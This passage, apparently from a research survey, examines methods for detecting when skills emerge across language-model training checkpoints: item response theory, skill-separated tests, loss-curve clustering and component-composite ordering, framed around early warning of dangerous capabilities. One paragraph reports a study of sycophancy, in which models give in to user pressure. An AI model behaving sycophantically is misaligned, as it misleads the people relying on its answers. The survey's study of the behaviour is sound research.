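One way round this is to keep the item parameters fixed and estimate ability separately for each group of items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for 114 models on 32 groups. They found that reward models, which developers train to grade other models' answers, were better than their own average at judging preferences and worse at factual questions. These differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale. A developer could repeat the calculation at every checkpoint and look for a group whose ability estimate rises above the rest. Small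 groups would give noisy estimates, though. Even if ten items with a = 1.5 all match the model's ability exactly in difficulty, the standard error is 0.42, about as large as the differences Land and Bikel found. Someone also has to sort the items by skill first, as the makers of tests of named skills do.

These methods don't work for a skill that no existing model has. Hofmann and colleagues point out that IRT assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that all the calibration models fail. The tester then can't tell which of these items a better model should solve first. For a new dangerous capability, the most important items might all be in this group.

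### Whether item parameters transfer to checkpoints

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their items on finished models and applied the results to partly trained ones. They had to assume that if one item is harder than another for finished models, it is also harder for a model early in training. Their smooth curves suggest that the item parameters remain useful, but they did not refit the parameters on checkpoints to see whether they changed.

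Transfer between languages gives some idea of what might go wrong. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT separately to translated versions of two benchmarks, using just over 100 models for each. For a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, they measured how similarly the items ranked in different languages, from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). The similarity was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. After adjusting for how hard each language was overall, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of items from a multilingual MMLU still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

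If training stages differ in the way that languages do, difficulty estimates would carry over to checkpoints better than discrimination estimates. But Fluid Benchmarking's information formula squares discrimination, so the less stable parameter strongly influences which items a checkpoint receives. The simpler Rasch model could be safer. In Dhar and colleagues' MMLU experiments, choosing items in one language with the Rasch model preserved the ranking of models in another language better than choosing them with the two-parameter model. The median rank correlation was 0.88 for the Rasch model and 0.78 for the two-parameter model.

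Evidence from new model families is more encouraging. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calibrated items on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen family and Amazon. Adaptive testing reached an average rank correlation of 0.76 with the full results, compared with 0.63 for a fixed set of the most informative items. On both versions of TruthfulQA, the fixed set put the three models in roughly reverse order. Ranking only three models is a coarse test, but these failures show that a fixed set can produce a wrong ranking with no sign of error.

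*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines which items lead a model's training checkpoints to give in to pressure from a user. It scores each checkpoint's pattern on a scale from 0, where the pattern adds nothing to what the checkpoint's answers without pressure already predict, to 1, the final model's own pattern. Pretraining checkpoints from three model lineages scored at most 0.15, even when they gave in often. The patterns of neighbouring checkpoints also had little in common, and the final pattern formed in post-training. The study measures a behaviour rather than a skill, and its calculation removes the ordinary answers in which stable item difficulty would appear. Still, it shows that for some safety-relevant traits, item parameters from finished models might be almost useless for measuring a checkpoint.

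The obvious solution is to calibrate on checkpoints. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used 6,612 checkpoints from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures, to predict which mixture would be best at 1 billion parameters. They fitted the items on five of the mixtures and tested the results on the other 20, using only 50 items per benchmark. Their method matched the best conventional one on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It found no useful trend on HellaSwag, WinoGrande or BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions), where nearly all the items had similar difficulty and discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues got one of their smoothest curves from HellaSwag, but telling similar mixtures apart is harder than seeing progress over a whole run.

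Even when item parameters transfer well, mislabelled items can make progress look like decline, because a model gives the official answer to them less often as it improves. Land and Bikel detect such items with a four-parameter model, whose fourth parameter, the ceiling, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the official answer. They fit each item once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if the second fit is better. According to labels from a strong language model, 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items were mislabelled. But a low ceiling can also mean that an item is too hard for even the best models tested. Automatically deleting every flagged item could therefore remove the hardest items, which may be where a new capability would first appear.

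### Using answer probabilities

Marking answers only as right or wrong can hide gradual progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed by trying finer scoring rules. For example, the probability that a model gives the correct option might rise from 10% to 35% between checkpoints, but the answer is still marked wrong if a wrong option stays at 40%.

Truong and colleagues built these probabilities into IRT with Beta-IRT, which keeps the same curve but fits it to the probability of the correct answer. In a simulation with the Rasch model, two test takers were enough to recover the item difficulties almost perfectly, whereas fitting right-or-wrong answers took at least 64 for comparable accuracy. That result depends on simulated probabilities that differed from the curve by only about one percentage point, and real models will fit the curve less closely.

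They also split each benchmark in half by difficulty, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy half, and used that estimate to predict its score on the hard half. The predictions were close on most benchmarks. Ability on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, also predicted performance on ARC Challenge, and the two abilities had a correlation of 0.99. A developer could in principle use this method to anticipate progress on items that a checkpoint still gets wrong. However, the difficulty estimates for the hard items came from other checkpoints that had already answered them. The method therefore predicts when a model will make progress that similar models have already made, but it doesn't warn of new abilities.

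Probabilities also cause trouble if a developer switches to right-or-wrong marks during training, because the developer could mistake the change in format for a gain in ability. Takayama and Shimizu estimated the abilities of 22 models on MMLU from answer probabilities on one leaderboard and from right-or-wrong marks on another. The estimates based on marks tended to be higher. Much of the gap closed when they converted each set of probabilities into a single answer by taking the most likely option.

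Many important tasks have no answer options, and when a model reasons at length before answering, there is no simple way to calculate its probability of giving the correct answer. The developer can instead have the model attempt the task many times and use its success rate. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. Truong and colleagues applied their method to such success rates, using 12 models and up to 2,500 attempts at each question. They removed questions with extremely low success rates because these do little to distinguish models, but a developer looking for the first signs of a dangerous skill would want to keep them.

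### Looking for several abilities at once

If one score is too crude, researchers can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why models' scores on certain tests rise and fall together. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder.

Burnell and colleagues were the first to try this with language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Of the three, comprehension was most closely related to model size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. An overall average could have hidden this trade-off, so tracking the factors separately might help a developer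 follow changes during post-training.

Later studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, which found a general factor that influenced every test and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, including instruction following and reasoning within particular domains, and finds they stay stable when the set of models or tasks changes somewhat. It also shows how to score a new model on the eight factors, which a developer could do for each checkpoint.

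*Sloth* (2024) assumes that a few hidden skills account for results on many benchmarks, and estimates how these skills grow with a model's parameter count and amount of training data. Model families share part of the fit, so results from one family help predict results for another. The method can predict how well larger models perform, including on complex tasks that involve coding or emotional intelligence.

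These factors are much broader than the skills a developer would want a warning about. "Reasoning" could improve without any change in the ability to find a software flaw, or the reverse. Burnell and colleagues also caution that the factors depend on the tests in the analysis, so a skill that no test covers cannot appear as a factor. Most of these results come from comparing finished models, so two abilities may look like one factor because larger models have more of both, even though a single training run could develop them at different times.

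The weighted sum creates another difficulty for composite skills. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes abilities that can make up for each other from those that can't. Someone who is bad at recognising faces can still recognise a friend by voice. But a model that is good at only chemistry or only planning might be unable to do a task that requires both.

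Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in chemistry and −3 in planning, and the task has a difficulty of 0 in each. If the abilities add up, they cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%. If the model must succeed at both parts independently, its chance is 95% × 5%, or about 5%. A developer relying on the sum would expect the composite skill too early and not know that planning was the missing part.

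## Testing one skill at a time on public checkpoints

A researcher can find out when a model learned to add fractions by testing every checkpoint on adding fractions. A skill-separated test does this for many skills at once, with separate items and a separate score for each. A skill's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which its score passes a fixed threshold.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a list of skills, often borrowed from a school curriculum or a database. The boundaries between skills are hard to draw. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) contrasts skills with facts. A model either states that Paris is the capital of France or it doesn't, but "solving linear equations" covers many types of problem, and a student who is weak at fractions can still get some fraction problems right. A score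 of 50% could mean that the model has half-learned the skill, or that it uses a faulty method that happens to work on half the items. Splitting the skill into narrower ones helps, but the tester then has to write more items.

Each item should require only the skill it tests. This is hard because almost every item also requires reading. If a model fails a word problem about buying apples, the tester can't tell whether it misread the story or got the sum wrong. Giving the model the same sum with and without a story would distinguish the two errors.

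The pass mark has to be well above the expected score from guessing, because the tester is looking for the first pass among many checkpoints. Suppose a skill has 20 items with four options each, and the pass mark is 50%. A model that guesses every answer has a 1.4% chance of passing at any one checkpoint. But over Pythia's 154 checkpoints, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least once if it guessed independently each time. Raising the pass mark to 70% cuts that chance to less than 0.5%.

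Different formats also need different marks. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, measure the probability s that a model gives the right answer and adjust it for the chance level c:

(s − c) / (1 − c).

A fact counts as learned when the result is above 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 60% for an open question, 70% for a question with four options and 80% for a true-or-false statement. The test averages over ten wordings of each question and moves the correct option through every position, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the first option.

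Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so most researchers test a sample. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which compares the order of skills across nine models, uses about 20 checkpoints from each. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, including 12 from the first 1,000 steps, which helps in tracking skills that appear very early. Its Olmo 3 sample has no checkpoints between step 512,000 and step 1,024,000, a gap of just over a third of pretraining.

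### School mathematics

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) takes its list of skills from the Common Core, a mathematics curriculum that 41 US states have adopted. It uses 44 of the curriculum's 229 standards for kindergarten to eighth grade, leaving out those that require diagrams or explanations. It splits four of the 44 into parts, for example by separating fractions from decimals, which gives 49 skills.

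For each skill, a program generates problems in symbols and a solver works out the answers. The program follows the limits in the standard, so in one first-grade skill no number in the working can exceed 20. GPT-4 turns each problem into words, often as a short story, and then translates it back into symbols without seeing the original. If the two versions have different answers, the program discards the problem. Mishra and colleagues checked 245 problems by hand and found that 30 did not match their original symbols. The back-translation step caught 25 of these and also discarded seven good problems.

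The finished test has 4,900 problems, or about 100 per skill, so the standard error of a skill's score is at most 5 percentage points. Follow-up questions bring the total to 9,607. Generating all of them cost about $330, so a developer could afford to generate new ones for every training run, which would keep them out of the model's training data.

Results from 23 finished models show that similar average scores can hide large differences on individual skills. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 89% and 86% overall, but Opus was much better at fractions. The models averaged 78% on sixth-grade problems but only 59% on fifth-grade ones. Fractions may explain this gap too, because three of the seven fifth-grade skills are about fractions and none of the four sixth-grade skills is specifically about them.

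The 2025 version of the study, *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, tracks the skills through the training of Amber, OLMo 2 and Pythia 12B. In all three models, the seventh-grade skills that use decimals appeared earlier and improved faster than those that use fractions, some of which the models never learned. Mishra and colleagues suggest that decimals are easier because 0.28 + 0.45 looks much like 28 + 45, whereas adding 7/3 and 2/5 first requires finding a common denominator. They also suggest that some models learned to multiply and divide fractions relatively quickly because this takes fewer steps than adding them. Another possible explanation for why decimals are easier is that the models split them into tokens in much the same way as whole numbers.

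Having to read the problem also affected the order in which the models learned skills. In second grade, the models did better at adding as many as four two-digit numbers than at word problems with one or two steps, even though the sums in the word problems were easier. Testing only with word problems would have made the models seem to learn the arithmetic later than they did. These exceptions suggest that the order in which people learn skills is an unreliable guide to when a model will learn them.

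Mishra and colleagues checked whether the models were relying on surface patterns by asking a follow-up question that changed a number in the problem or added new information. Scores on the original problems and the follow-ups both rose during training, but the gap between them widened. Mishra and colleagues think the gap widened because the models were solving harder problems, which have harder follow-ups.

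Instruction tuning improved most of Amber's skills, but it left many of OLMo 2's unchanged or worse and worsened most skills in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Skills that need several steps of reasoning tended to improve. None of the models improved at solving pairs of simultaneous equations, which was extremely hard for them before tuning.

Amber may have benefited more because it started weaker, having trained on 1.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 4 trillion for the other two. OLMo 2 had also ended its pretraining with high-quality mathematical and scientific text, and tuning may have undone some of the gains from that text. Three models are too few to separate these explanations, but the results do show that a skill profile measured before post-training may not hold afterwards.

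### One fact in six test formats

A single test format can also mislead. A model that picks the right capital city from four options may not be able to name it unaided. To check for this, Elhelo and colleagues put 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, into six formats each and ran them on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One hundred of the checkpoints came from the main pretraining stage, about 14,000 steps apart, and the other five came from later stages.

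They treat a format as usable from the first checkpoint at which the model passes on at least 25% of the facts in that format. If the model stores each fact in one place that every format can reach, then once it passes on a fact in one format, it should pass in every other usable format too. For example, suppose a model can first complete "The capital city of France is" at step 85,000, and multiple choice becomes usable at step 99,000. The model should then pass the multiple-choice question about France by step 99,000. If it doesn't, the fact has not carried over, even if the model passes at the next checkpoint.

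| Format | When the format became usable | Facts that carried over in time |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | Step 70,000 | 32% |
| Filling in a blank | Step 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72% |
| Picking the wrong answer | Step 868,000 | 42% |
| True or false | End of long-document training | 65% |

Overall, 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs failed to carry over in time, compared with 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Moving the pass threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 changed the smaller model's rate by no more than three percentage points, but raising it to 0.8 lowered the larger model's rate to 33.5%.

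A fact that arrived one checkpoint late counts as a failure, so these rates don't mean that half of the facts stayed limited to one format permanently. But Elhelo and colleagues left out 175 failures in which the model had since lost either the format or the fact in its other formats. Counting those would have raised the smaller model's failure rate to about 55%. Those cases also show that a model can pass a test at one checkpoint and fail it later.

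How often a fact carried over from one format to another depended strongly on the starting format. When a model could already produce a fact by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question, it carried over to other formats 40% to 94% of the time. When the model could pick out the right or wrong answer from a list, the fact carried over to formats other than true-or-false only 3% to 42% of the time. Recognising an answer probably requires less knowledge than producing it.

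A pass on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce the same information unaided, and failure in one format is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A developer who relied on true-or-false statements would have concluded that Olmo 3 knew very few of these facts for almost all of pretraining, when it could already complete sentences about many of them. Testing several formats and treating the first pass in any of them as the warning would be safer, but it would also cause more false alarms.

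Elhelo and colleagues then looked for a cause inside four finished models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of components that the model needed only for that combination. In one test on countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on the target combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%.

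In a test on famous landmarks, switching off the components for one format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Tests that allow reasoning may therefore reveal knowledge that does not show up in direct answers. These findings all concern well-known facts, and a skill such as writing an exploit may not divide between formats at the same rates.

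### Finding skills without a list

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) start from examples instead of a list of skills. A model should improve at the same time on examples that need the same skill, so a researcher could find skills by grouping examples whose losses fall together. This doesn't work well if an example needs several skills, because its loss mixes the gains from all of them. Their method, POLCA, therefore breaks the loss down both by example and by direction in parameter space, meaning a particular combination of changes to the model's parameters.

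Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285 = 632, the ones column adds up to 12, so the model has to write 2 and carry 1 to the tens. The tens column then adds up to 13, so it has to carry 1 to the hundreds. They knew that carrying was a skill in this task and wanted to see whether POLCA would find it without having it specified in advance. POLCA has four steps.

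1. **Choose the directions.** Every 200 training steps, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions they already have. This gives 50 directions over the run.

2. **Divide up each change in loss.** Let θ_t be the parameters at checkpoint t, b a direction of length one, and ∇L(x; θ_t) the slope of the loss on output digit x. The change in that digit's loss due to movement along b is approximately

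   (b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)).

The change in a digit's loss along direction b is roughly the slope of the loss along b multiplied by how far the parameters moved along b. If the slope is −5 and the parameters move by 0.02, the loss falls by about 0.1. If another digit's slope is zero, the same movement barely changes its loss. The full method adds a small correction for curvature.

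3. **Add up the changes.** Summing them over the run gives each digit one curve per direction. The researchers discard directions along which the average loss rises, and within each remaining direction they discard digits whose own loss rises. This removes almost half of the 5,000 test digits from a typical direction.

4. **Group the curves.** For each direction separately, a clustering algorithm finds digits whose curves have similar shapes and timing.

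Along the second direction, 90% of the digits in one cluster needed a carry. In the best such cluster along any direction, 97% did, and that cluster contained 74% of the relevant carry digits, not counting those the algorithm marked as outliers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones, but no cluster had more than 51% carry digits. That is close to chance, since two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time.

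| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carry digits in a cluster | Clusters whose sharpest change came after the average loss levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The last column supports the claim that a model can still be learning after its loss curve flattens. However, the formula used for that column finds the point where each curve accelerates most. Even a curve that bends gently has such a point, so the column shows when a change happened but not whether it was abrupt.

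Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where they had no known skills to check the clusters against. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two others moved in opposite directions. One held noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other held similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss found only a simpler skill, continuing a noun split into several tokens.

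POLCA would be hard to use on a large model because finding the directions of sharpest curvature takes a lot of computing and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints. The addition experiment measured the loss every 20 steps for 10,000 steps, whereas a Pythia model has only one checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of its run. The random directions in the table would need less computing and still revealed carrying, but they missed nearly all the late changes. POLCA also uses the whole run to choose directions and group curves, so it works in hindsight. To get a warning from it, a developer would have to repeat the analysis during training and recognise a cluster before its skill had fully developed. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not try this.

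### Listed skills or discovered ones

Developers can use a named test to check for a skill they already have in mind. A test of exploit writing, for example, shows directly whether a model can write working exploits, which a cluster of similar loss curves doesn't. But a list of tests leaves out any skill its makers didn't think of or couldn't mark. Even with a written curriculum to work from, Mishra and colleagues covered only 19% of the standards for the grades they studied, largely because a program can't easily generate or mark questions on the rest. A list of dangerous skills would probably have the same bias towards tasks with short, checkable answers.

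POLCA's discovered clusters also miss skills that are absent or rare in the text used to measure the loss. A cluster needed at least 150 of the 5,000 digits in the addition experiment and at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. POLCA would miss a skill that matters for only one token in a thousand. A developer could choose test text in which that skill is more common, but would then have to list some skills in advance.

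Someone also has to work out what each cluster means. For the Wikipedia model, the researchers labelled clusters by the parts of speech in and just before each token, then refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples. This procedure favours grammatical skills, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many others. Two people could describe the same ten examples differently. A developer might see a cluster improve quickly without knowing whether the skill it represents is dangerous.

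Lists of skills written by people may also divide skills differently from the way the model does. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) fed worked solutions to mathematics problems into Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then averaged the activations over each solution and found the directions along which these averages varied most. GPT-5 described the solutions at each end of every direction.

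Llama's main direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. Qwen's ran from symbolic calculus to proofs about strategies in combinatorial games. School subjects such as calculus and number theory separated to some extent along Llama's second direction, but not along its first, which reflected how a solution proceeds more than its topic. A test organised by subject could therefore average together problems that lie far apart along the model's main direction.

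The contrast between the two models is less clear. GPT-5 wrote the labels after seeing the examples, and Kang and colleagues admit that such labels can be coarse. In both models, the second direction starts from elementary numeric computation. The opposite end is labeled "advanced theoretical analysis" in one model and "abstract theorem reasoning" in the other, and these labels could easily describe the same thing.

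Kang and colleagues also tested their directions by using them to choose training data. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.8% on three mathematics tests after training on 10,000 examples selected this way, compared with 52.0% for random examples. Two datasets based on human-defined skills gave 56.3% and 29.0%. Selecting data with the model's own directions was therefore only 1.5 points better than using the better human-defined dataset, and they had used short trial runs to pick the most promising direction.

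This study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps the same divisions throughout training. If the divisions shift, a direction taken from an early checkpoint may mean something else later. Using the final model's directions would keep the measurement consistent, but a developer can't get them until training ends.

Named tests are better for skills that a developer already worries about, because they work at any checkpoint and their results need little interpretation. Clustering is more useful for finding skills that the named tests miss. After a small training run, a developer could look for clusters that no named test explains, write new items for them, and add those items to the tests for the next, larger run.

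## Whether component skills appear before the skills built from them

If models reliably learned the components of a composite skill before the skill itself, a developer could track the components and treat their appearance as a warning that the composite skill may follow. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses public checkpoints to test whether models learn in this order. It proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that different models acquire skills in the same stable order, with composite skills appearing after their components.

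### Tasks with known components

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital, translating a word and judging whether a conclusion follows. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. One turns a verb into its gerund and capitalises the result, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another translates a Spanish word into English and reverses the letters, so "hola" becomes "olleh". An answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly.

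They tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. If evenly spaced, these would be 50 billion tokens apart, although the Pythia runs end at 300 billion. In the text they give the number of models as nine, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, but they list ten in the main comparison, which matches its 45 pairs. The ten are four sizes of Pythia, three sizes of OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Amber and CrystalCoder.

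### How closely the models agreed

For the main comparison, the researchers counted a task as having emerged once a model got 80% of its items right. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early in every model. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by gerunds and plurals, then translation, and finally many harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

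A model's size seems to matter at least as much as its family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 agreed more closely with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92) than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (0.72), even though a different organisation trained Pythia on different text.

Part of the agreement comes from tasks that the models never learned. The study ranks these as tied for last, so if two models fail the same tasks, their orders will seem to agree. Suppose two models each learn 78 of 90 tasks, in unrelated orders, and both fail the other 12. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.35. If they both failed the same 30, it would be about 0.69. Shared failures on this scale are plausible, because 14 of the 38 composites involve reversing letters, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training. Models of similar size probably fail more of the same tasks, which may be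 why the orders for the small OLMo 2 and Pythia models matched so well. The average of 0.81 therefore reflects both agreement about which tasks are too hard and agreement about the order of the rest. Recalculating it on only the tasks that both models learned would separate the two.

### Measuring each model against its own best score

The agreement also depends on how the researchers define emergence. In an appendix, they compared nine of the models (36 pairs) under four definitions.

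| Score that counts as emergence | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers attribute this to weak models reaching a fraction of their own best score without being able to do the task. Suppose the threshold is half a model's best score, and a weak model never gets more than two of 20 items right. It needs only one correct answer, which it could get by luck at an early checkpoint. A stronger model that eventually gets 18 right needs nine. The weak model is then recorded as acquiring early a skill it never learned, whereas a fixed threshold would put that skill last. Relative thresholds also separate the skills that a fixed threshold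 would tie for last place, which removes the agreement that came from models failing at the same skills.

The individual pairs mostly fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the 50% threshold with half of each model's best score, the correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B fell from 0.72 to 0.09. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and the similarly weak Pythia 410M barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.87. But the correlation also fell from 0.91 to 0.49 between Amber and CrystalCoder, which both have 7 billion parameters. CrystalCoder trained on much more code, so the two may have different strengths.

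A fixed threshold is more useful to a developer, who needs to know when a model becomes good enough at a task to be dangerous. But the order in which skills reach the threshold partly reflects their difficulty. If every skill improved from the start of training, and the easier ones improved faster, they would still reach the threshold in much the same order.

### Composites that arrived before their components

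In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite skill emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it came before one of them, which the study calls a weak inversion, and in three it came before both, a strong inversion. For a composite with two components, a random order would produce each of these outcomes a third of the time, or about 25 times in 76. The expected order was therefore much more common than chance would predict, and strong inversions were much rarer.

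These figures are less encouraging for a developer who wants the components to warn of the composite. In the 22 inversions, a developer who waited for both components would have been too late. Some of the 54 successes would not have helped either. A composite that appears at the same checkpoint as its last component counts as in order, but the developer gets no advance notice. A composite that the model never learns also counts, because the study places it last, but its components would have raised a false alarm.

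All three strong inversions involve the task of giving the first letter of a text. The simple version uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so a model may find a composite easier than the test of its supposed component. Some composite items also have a shortcut. For example, a model can give the first letter of the Spanish translation of "hello" without translating, because "hello" and "hola" both start with h.

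A model could also pass a component test and still lack the skill the composite needs. The capitalisation test, for example, uses single letters, but the composites require the model to capitalise whole words. To use components as a warning, a developer would have to test them on the same kind of input as the composite.

### Predicting a learning curve from internal vectors

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also predicts how a model's score on a composite changes during training, without using any of its scores on that composite. The method has three steps.

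1. **Describe each task by a vector.** The researchers run the model on prompts for the task and keep only those it answers correctly. They record its activations at the last token of each prompt, just before it answers, and average them. For eight models they used all the activations at one layer, and for OLMo 2 13B they used the outputs of selected attention heads. The result is a function vector, a summary of what the model computes when it does the task.

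2. **Measure how similar the tasks are.** The similarity between tasks with vectors v_i and v_j is

   K = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / (2σ²)),

   where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0.

3. **Combine the other tasks' scores.** A method called kernel ridge regression converts the similarities into weights. The predicted score at training step t is

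   w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …,

   where a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the model's scores on the other tasks at that step.

The weights depend only on the vectors, so they stay the same throughout training. If a model scored 80% and 40% at some checkpoint on two tasks with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its predicted score on the composite would be 68%.

The researchers predicted curves for 26 composite skills, after excluding those whose scores barely changed. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models. In OLMo 2 7B, the predicted curve for translating French into English and capitalising the result had an R² of 0.99, compared with only 0.51 for English into French.

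This R² is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a predicted curve can score well if it has the right shape but is too high or too low. When the researchers made predictions from simple tasks alone, the R² for OLMo 2 13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Across all nine models, the average error rose from about 11 points to 24. Good predictions therefore needed scores on other composites, and a developer with only component scores would predict much less accurately how well the model could combine the component skills.

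Learning curves also tend to rise, so any two are likely to be correlated. The study does not compare its predictions with a plain average of the other tasks' curves, a comparison that would show how much the vectors contribute.

The method predicts a model's score on a composite task at step 50,000 from its scores on other tasks at the same step, so it estimates what the model can do now rather than forecasting what it will do later. The researchers also smoothed each curve across neighbouring checkpoints, which mixes later scores into earlier ones.

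The function vectors are another problem because they are built from a model's correct answers, and a model that can't yet do a task has none. Neither the main text nor the appendices state which checkpoint supplied the vectors. The equations use a single vector for each task without specifying a training step, which suggests that all the vectors came from one checkpoint. If that was the final checkpoint, a developer would not have the vectors until training ended. Building them from earlier checkpoints would still require some correct answers on the composite task. The method might reduce testing by estimating scores between occasional tests, but a forecast would have to use only measurements from before the skill appeared.

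### Stable order, changing dates

Even if skills appear in a stable order, the point in training when they appear can change. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used tasks from the same suite to test a 254-million-parameter model trained on formal logic before any ordinary text. The model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. They kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80% within about 100 billion tokens, so the result provides little evidence about harder skills.

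The loss barely reflected this difference. A third model, which had first trained on nested brackets and similar patterns, finished with the same perplexity (a measure calculated from the loss) as the logic-trained model, but it averaged 80.3% on the 17 tasks while the logic-trained model averaged 87.4%. A developer who used the loss to date these skills would have expected both models to have the same abilities.

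Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that more basic behaviours also appear in a stable order but at varying points in training. They tested 1,418 checkpoints from transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared the probabilities each model gave to words in ordinary sentences with simple statistics from its training text. Every model's predictions moved from matching overall word frequencies to matching the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest tested.

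Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps did not make the timing more consistent. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV is limited because it comes from models with at most 169 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens. The phases also describe all of a model's predictions, so they don't identify any particular skill.

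### Repeated runs with different random seeds

*PolyPythias* includes ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data, so differences between them can't come from size, data or architecture. Across seeds and sizes, the models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, and average scores followed similar curves. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were exceptions, with sudden spikes in the loss and drops in performance.

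The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000. If two models would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 63%. Two runs can therefore have nearly identical average scores while succeeding on different items. *PolyPythias* does not compare the order in which separate skills appear, so it supports the claim that runs go through broad phases at similar times, but not that they acquire narrow skills at similar times.

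### The comparison with children

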